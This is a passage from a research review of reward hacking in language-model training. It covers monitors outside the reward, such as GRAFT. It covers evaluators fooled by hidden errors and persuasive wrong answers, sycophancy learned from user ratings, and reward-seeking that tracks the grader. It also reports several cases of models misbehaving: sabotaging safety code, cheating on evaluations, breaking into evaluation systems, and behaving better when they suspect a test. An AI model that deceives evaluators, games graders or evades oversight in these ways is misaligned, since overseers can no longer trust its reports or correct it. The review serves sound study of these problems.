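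The difference may partly depend on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's, which might make it easier for Gemini models to learn to leave things out of their reasoning.

The harm may also affect later models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident if a model's reasoning is misleading. If they use that reasoning to train later models, those models could partly inherit the habit. OpenAI aims to keep written reasoning out of the reward, which preserves it as evidence but doesn't settle what to do about the hacks it reveals.

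### GRAFT: a monitor outside the reward

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, proposed a way to use a monitor in training without letting it change the reward. Their method, GRAFT, lets the policy learn to hack but tries to confine what it learns to a part of the network that developers can remove:

1. The designers add two sets of new neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to discard.
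2. The model attempts the task with both sets switched on. It earns the usual reward, even if the monitor flags the attempt.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the disposable set, with twice the usual weight. Otherwise it updates both sets.
4. The model also practises with only the permanent set switched on, in a similar environment that offers no opportunity to hack.
5. After training, the designers remove the disposable set.

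With an ordinary penalty, a hack that the monitor misses gets more reward than one it catches, so training pushes the policy towards hacks that go undetected. GRAFT gives both the same reward, which removes that push.

The main test used an 8-billion-parameter model and arithmetic puzzles similar to those in the VARL experiment. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor could detect only one of them. With no monitor, the model learned to cheat in most attempts, almost always in the detectable way. A penalty eliminated that form of cheating, but the model then cheated in another way, which the monitor could not detect, in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

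With GRAFT, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts while both sets were on. Once the researchers removed the disposable set, the model rarely cheated in any way. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible. When the researchers instead updated both sets on every attempt and then removed one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the monitor's flags did help reduce cheating.

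Ward and colleagues also applied a version of the method to a 32-billion-parameter model, which they trained by supervised learning on recorded coding attempts that included hacks. The model never hacked in their tests, even when the prompts encouraged it, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings.

GRAFT depends on the monitor catching the hacks that the policy finds first. If the policy settled on a hack that the monitor never flags, training would update both sets and could leave the hack in the permanent one. Six smaller tests are somewhat reassuring, because catching some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the forms that the monitor missed. However, the missed forms were often similar to the caught ones, such as different words that earned the same undeserved bonus. The researchers also penalised flagged hacks in these tests when only the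 permanent set was on, so the reward depended partly on the monitor.

Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, may sometimes be enough. It adds an instruction to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards. It performed worse than GRAFT in the main test but matched it in a version where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating.

### A fair test

These experiments used different models, tasks and judges, so they cannot show how much hacking a step judge generally adds or prevents. A direct comparison would give several copies of one model the same amount of training on the same long coding tasks. One copy would receive only a final check. Three others would receive the final check plus one addition: step scores from a frozen judge, step scores from a judge that the researchers keep retraining, or GRAFT with the same judge as its monitor and no step scores. For a fifth copy, the judge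 would read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

The researchers would plant several flaws in the tasks and tell the judge about only some of them. They would then count how often each copy exploited each flaw, using records kept out of training. If step scores also reduced exploitation of the hidden flaws, and kept doing so as training continued, supporters would have good evidence that more checks leave fewer ways to cheat. If exploitation moved from the known flaws to the hidden ones, critics would be right about that judge. Repeating the test with larger policies and the same judge would show how soon any benefit disappears.

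The researchers would also want to know which part of the reward had made a hack more common, since a flaw in the final check needs a different fix from a flaw in the judge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Applying it to each copy might show whether the step scores discouraged the hack, rewarded it, or had no effect on it.

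## Can evaluators tell good work from work that looks good?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to fool its evaluators by putting its claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators were comparing short video clips, which gave them little sense of depth. They preferred clips in which the grasp looked real, so the reward model learned to reward the appearance of a grasp. Once someone noticed the problem, the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distance.

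Evaluators don't have to be perfect. Suppose they misjudge 10% of all work at random. They then approve good work 90% of the time and bad work 10% of the time, so a policy still does best by doing good work. But if evaluators always approve one kind of bad work, training will favour it over good work, which they approve only 90% of the time.

For some qualities, such as style, looking good is the goal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents style as the most compelling way to understand what RLHF does, and readers are good judges of whether a reply sounds friendly. Their approval is less reliable when quality depends on something they cannot see or do not have time to check.

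### Work that happens out of sight

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what AI systems learn from RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it.

Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1. The total is 11 for a success, −4 for an open failure and −5 for a hidden failure. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have hidden a failure (−5) or never tried to install it (1). If an evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, the log's expected reward is −2.

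A hidden failure therefore looks better than an open one. If the installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors appears to return 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 but actually returns 3. Logging everything has an apparent and actual return of 3.5. RLHF reinforces whatever looks best, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

With these numbers, open logging looks better only if the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than 83% likely to hide a failure. But a suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. The last two columns of the table show this problem when the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

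| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True return (50% success) | How it looks (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | How it looks (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case the assistant should stop, but stopping looks terrible to the evaluator. Instead it attempts an installation that will probably fail, because this at least shows that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that when RLHF and the true reward favour different policies, the policy from RLHF has at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the evaluator.

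One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the formula used to fit the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy, and it corrected three, one of them by luck. It failed in the 50% case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has turned off error messages, so no comparison can show whether people value these two outcomes differently. The remedy also requires designers to know what evaluators believe about things they cannot see.

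### Approval without correctness

Evaluators can also have all the evidence but too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two groups. In the first, 35 people hired through a freelance site had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They could read the passage, the two possible answers and the model's argument for its choice. In the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

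The models had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they simulated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
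|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The answers themselves hardly became more correct. Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the readers did only slightly better than chance even before RLHF. Afterwards, the model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

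Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The policy could still learn to sound right, even though it could rarely work out the right answer.

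Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

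The original study still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry, but it is weak evidence that a well-built RLHF pipeline does so. The study fits Lang and colleagues' analysis better, because the reward model lacked the evidence it needed and the policy learned to produce answers that looked good without that evidence.

### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user ratings. In an earlier study that Carroll also helped lead, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The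 users could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In another task, users described temptations such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to identify those users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

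A chatbot can score higher by encouraging only the users who reward encouragement. If 2% of users give encouragement a score of 1 and sensible advice 0, and the rest do the opposite, sensible advice for everyone averages 0.98. Encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else sensible advice averages 1. The harm affects one conversation in fifty, so a general test may miss it. In the experiment, the chatbot trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. Paid evaluators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

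These users were simulations designed to be exploitable. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, days after its release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

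Before OpenAI released this version of GPT‑4o, the model did well on automatic evaluations and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgement. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a weakness shared by 2% of them would affect 10 million people.

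Other studies also found that approval can reward the wrong thing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people clearly prefer AI that gives them unconditional validation. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's responses that received the top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. But on a shopping task, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

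People may evaluate work better after they see its results. In an experiment in *RLHS* (2025), participants decided whether to buy a product on a chatbot's advice and rated the chatbot. They then learned more about the outcome and rated the chatbot again. Satisfaction with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell once people knew the outcome. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome reduced this drop. The method depends on simulating the outcome accurately, which is harder for career advice than for advice about a purchase.

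### A fault that no single answer reveals

A user could recognise GPT-4o's flattery in one conversation, but some faults are visible only across many. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to receive higher scores from this reward than other answers to the same problem.

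The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. As mentions increased under Nerdy during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Developers reused some of the models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could strengthen the habit in later models.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company therefore instructed its coding agent never to mention creatures such as goblins unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A single mention of a goblin is harmless, even charming, so an evaluator who reads one answer at a time has no reason to object. A program that counts words across thousands of answers would easily find the repeated mentions.

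### Learners that can steer their evaluators

The goblins spread without any planning by the model, but a learner that plans ahead could deliberately influence what people teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that pursue a reward while still finding out what it is. In one example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10 if that is the goal, but becoming a doctor earns only 1 if that is the goal.

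If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 whatever the goal, because a reward of 9 is still better than 1. The child has then chosen a goal without learning anything. If both parents would say "doctor", the child may avoid asking at all. In a simulation of this case, the learner went straight for the banker's money while still officially undecided. It valued this at 4.9, but its true return was −0.1.

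Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit such behaviour:

- A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the learner does can change the reward it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. This holds if the parents always agree, because asking either one simply reveals a fact.

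An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, so that it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. The process is still unriggable because each reward keeps its 50% chance.

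Armstrong and colleagues propose having the learner pursue the goal that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed policy, or if nobody had switched it on. The learner then gains nothing by influencing the goal people actually give it. But the designers have to define that hypothetical situation precisely. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that any process in which people can modify the goal while the system is running is almost certainly riggable. That includes much of the live feedback that lets people correct mistakes. In RLHF, developers can reduce the problem by freezing the reward model while the policy trains, since the policy then cannot change what it is rewarded for.

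### Helping people evaluate

One response to all these problems is to help the evaluators. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes training assistants on tasks that people can judge, then using them to help people judge harder ones. To evaluate a novel, for example, a person might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to look for gaps in it. The proposal assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that the assistants' errors do not build up from one round to the next.

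Later experiments tested assistants that write critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had inserted to mislead them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a critic made this mistake less often than the critic alone.

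Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisted evaluation has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training against an evaluator could produce. A critic also needs access to the right evidence. In the CUDA example, a critic that can inspect the computer would find the failed installation, but one given only the log would have no more evidence than the person does.

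### AI judges

Developers can also replace the person with an AI judge, which is cheap enough to run on every response and on logs that nobody has time to read. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, and it stopped the booking chatbot from lying about its success. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and the judge often missed this subtler behaviour.

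The judge was good at recognising blatant encouragement of harmful behaviour, but filtering did not always stop the chatbot from learning to encourage it. Borderline conversations still passed the filter, and training on them was enough to teach the chatbot to produce clearly harmful ones.

AI judges make some mistakes that people would not. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, a process reward model gave full marks to a stock sentence containing no mathematics, which no teacher would accept. An AI judge also has the same preferences in every comparison, whereas a group of people will disagree. That may be why Damani and colleagues' model wrote so many ominous stories when it was trained with only one AI judge.

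AI judges also make mistakes that resemble people's. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that a chatbot gave more positive feedback on work when the user said they liked it. An ordinary version of the chatbot did this about as often as versions designed to be sycophantic, while one designed to be objective did it much less. Developers should therefore keep the author's opinion from an AI judge where they can. The order of two responses can also affect which one a judge chooses, so the researchers had their own judge, GPT-4o, compare each pair in both orders.

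An AI judge can still look for faults that users enjoy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used GPT-4o to measure sycophancy at different stages of training. Its rubric counted emotional validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's premise as signs of sycophancy, though users might have rewarded both.

Agreement with people is a poor way to choose a judge, because a judge that copied people's mistakes would score higher than one that was always right. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with a human evaluator, almost as high as the 0.63 between two human evaluators. The full set of tests, which defined whether a program was correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human evaluator.

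An AI judge is more useful as a second check if it makes different mistakes from people. The students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF. If an AI judge approved 30% of those wrong programs, about 14% would get past both checks if its mistakes were unrelated to the students', but 30% would if the students had also approved every one that it approved. Training against both would push the policy towards the mistakes they share, so developers would have to keep measuring the overlap.

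### A test with known answers

Researchers could begin by repeating Wen and colleagues' study with full passages and current models. They would train copies of one model on judgements from different evaluators: people working alone, people with AI critiques, and an AI judge. Half of each group would see all the evidence, including logs of what the model did, and the other half only the model's report. The tasks would have known answers that the researchers kept out of training.

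During training, researchers would track how often each group approved wrong answers and whether the other groups caught them. If these approvals rose only among evaluators who saw just the report, better access to evidence would be the main remedy. If they also rose among evaluators with full evidence but not among those with critiques, assistance would be worth providing. If they rose in every group, more checking of the same kind would not be enough.

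The researchers should also include a few evaluators who are easy to flatter, and should give the model clues about which ones they are, because an average over all evaluators could hide the harm to these few. Advice about health or relationships can't be checked against an answer key, so the researchers would have to ask people again months later, once they had lived with the results.

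## Do the remedies hold when the learner is more capable?

The tests of VARL and MONA used language models far weaker than today's frontier systems. Greater capability could help, because a learner that can do a task honestly has less to gain from cheating. But a stronger learner can also find flaws in a reward that a weaker one never would, and the people who check its work do not improve as fast.

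### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains too long against an imperfect reward model. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so one large reward model stood in for human judgement, and its scores counted as the "gold" reward. The researchers used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, then peaked and fell, along the curve

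gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The number a sets how much training helps at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes offset that gain. The table uses invented values, with a set to 1.

| Distance d | Gold reward, b = 0.5 | Gold reward, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
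| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 8 | −0.32 | 1.35 |
| 12 | −2.91 | 0.07 |

With b at 0.5, gold reward peaks at a distance of about 2.7, and by 8 the policy is worse than when it started. A slightly better reward model moves the peak to about 4.5, but gold reward still declines after that. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the peak, and that a KL penalty gave about the same gold reward as stopping early.

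They also tried a policy five times as large. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but it peaked at about the same distance, so extra capability did not make over-optimisation worse. Both policies were tiny by current standards, however. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on faulty rewards, and the more capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the change was abrupt. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small networks merged onto the motorway normally, while larger ones held back the merging cars, which let the other cars drive faster. A developer who had tested only the small networks would have seen no sign of this.

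### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

One precaution is to check the reward model's accuracy before training a policy against it. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy if the data cover every possible behaviour. But they also proved that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a very bad policy.

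Suppose the cup robot can also throw the cup across the room, which smashes it. A throw has a true return of 0, and a delivery has a return of about 10. One training clip in 1,000 shows a throw. A reward model that gives the throw a return of 20 but is right about all the other clips has an average error of 0.02. A robot trained against this model throws the cup every time, because the model rates a throw higher than a delivery.

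For this dataset, an average error below about 0.009 would have ruled that out. If only one clip in a million showed a throw, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller. A more capable learner makes the problem harder because it can do more things that the data hardly cover.

Fluri and colleagues proved similar results for training with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference policy throws the cup in 0.1% of attempts and otherwise takes the detour, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 throws it in 97.5% of attempts.

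### Staying close to human behaviour

The robot that throws the cup has left ordinary behaviour far behind, yet the KL divergence records a move of only 6.6. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argued that staying close to a reference policy can work if designers measure the distance differently. They considered a written reward that correlates with the true one across the reference policy's behaviour, and proved that

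gain in true reward ≥ (gain in written reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, and r is the correlation. KL is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the written reward has risen by 1. If χ² is also 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.63. If χ² is 9, the bound falls to −0.34, so the true reward may have gone down. A penalty on χ² keeps it low enough for the bound to be useful. The penalty is also much harsher on rare behaviour. For the robot that went from throwing 0.1% of cups to throwing 97.5%, χ² is about 950.

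Laidlaw and colleagues penalized differences in the situations the two policies reach as well as in their actions, because a small change in action can lead to a quite new situation. In four realistic settings, including traffic control and RLHF, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. A language model's reference policy is a model that predicts people, not an actual person. A good model's predictions remain uncertain about what a person would do in a situation nobody has recorded, and a learner can exploit that uncertainty.

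Suppose something unprecedented happens in the room, and the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the owner responding by throwing every cup from then on. The real owner would never do this, but a policy that does incurs a total KL penalty of at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 with β at 1, because after the first few throws the predictor assigns a high probability to more. Spread over 10,000 cups, that is about 0.0007 per cup. Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A predictor that allows for many explanations must assign some probability to any behaviour with a short description, and maximising a reward can have a short description. They also fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem may matter in practice, though they thought the systems of the time were too weak to show it fully.

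Measuring distance by χ² answers only part of this objection. It raises the distance for the same switch to throwing cups from 6.9 to about 1,000. But designers can check the correlation between the written and the true reward only on behaviour that the reference policy produces fairly often, and the objection concerns situations that policy has never encountered.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The system keeps several plausible models of the person and never gives an action a higher probability than the lowest that any of them assigns. When the models' predictions differ, it asks the person. A robot built this way would not throw the cup, because at least one plausible model of the owner gives that action zero probability. The proposal is still theoretical, and a robot that often meets new situations would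 have to ask a lot of questions.

### The human ceiling on imitation

Pure imitation has no reward to over-optimise, but it also doesn't train the learner to outperform the people it copies. Suppose nobody has noticed a five-step route round the vase that would return 9.51, against 9.41 for the usual six steps. Training would penalise a clone that took the better route, because it would predict the recorded walks less well.

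A learner that imitates many people can do somewhat better than one that imitates a single person. If three people each choose the wrong door 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a policy that follows the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. A language model can also combine knowledge that is spread across thousands of specialists. But neither effect helps with a mistake that everyone makes or a method that nobody has tried.

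*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) compared a network trained on expert games with one that learned only by playing against itself. The network trained on expert games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training. Developers who want better-than-human performance therefore need some reward for results, and Go is unusual in having one that is exactly right.

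### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour at work

Frontier developers train on results and then rely partly on RLHF to correct what goes wrong. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this combination in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to hack rewards, then trained it on coding environments from the company's own training. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage it in 12% of attempts.

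The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it used tools to carry out work. This fits Fluri and colleagues' analysis, because the comparisons had covered one kind of situation and the misbehaviour survived in another. More varied RLHF prompts helped, as did inoculation prompting, which told the model that hacking was acceptable so that it did not learn to associate hacking with wrongdoing.

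However, developers can only vary the prompts in ways they have thought of. As models take on longer and less familiar work, the comparisons will probably cover a smaller share of the situations that arise.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

A model that follows its developers' intentions and one that follows whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the two agree. More training on the same reward cannot separate them, since both score equally well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. Their team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured it by changing what a model believed about its grader:

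1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, set in a world where the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

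The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models acted, so they contained no behaviour to imitate. They had to include both parties' preferences because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that the other party wanted the same thing. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted.

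The measure is the gap between the two copies:

gap = log-odds of the behaviour if the grader favours it − log-odds if the other party favours it

The log-odds of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

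They then examined four checkpoints from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The behaviours were harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

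Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

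Learning to hack seems to strengthen the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained in settings where they learned to cheat on coding tests. In one style test, the average shift was 86 percentage points for one model, up from 33 before that training, and 15 points for the other, up from 2. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader than those cheats.

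The o3 result comes from a single training run, and safety training might have changed it. Fine-tuning on false documents could also have had side effects, and a more capable model might notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs. Even so, the result is a problem for every remedy that relies on a judge, whether that judge is a process reward model, a human evaluator or an AI. A reward-seeking model will satisfy the judge as long as it expects the judge to score it, so good scores are little evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

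### Cheating rates in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models hacking exercises with rules about which systems and methods are allowed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model breaks a rule or goes outside the exercise. All the models attempted to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the number of models as five. An AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

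AISI saw no clear trend with capability, though five models are too few to rule one out, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal. Larger comparisons conflict. Rogero (2026) reviewed several for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third found less cheating among more capable models. Rogero also reports that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions, so a strong model could look honest only because the test was too easy for it.

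Greater capability may also make incidents worse without making them more frequent. When AISI accidentally set an impossible exercise, one model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to a test. A weaker model might have been just as inclined to cheat but could not have done this.

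Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

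| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and has the lowest cheating rate, so capable models clearly don't have to cheat often. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates of Google's own models differ almost eightfold. A hopeful interpretation is that developers can choose how much their models cheat. But the table doesn't show what the developers did differently, and low rates could come from better training or from tasks that are easy for strong models.

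### Models that recognise a test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested for this with a task built to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

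On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though the two tied in Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a public benchmark task that was not designed as a trap. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has mainly improved at avoiding obvious traps.

This work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave, and the result doesn't show how often the model suspects a test without being told. But there is similar evidence from OpenAI, which acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, internally distinguished environments that were easier to hack from harder ones,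 increasingly so as training went on.

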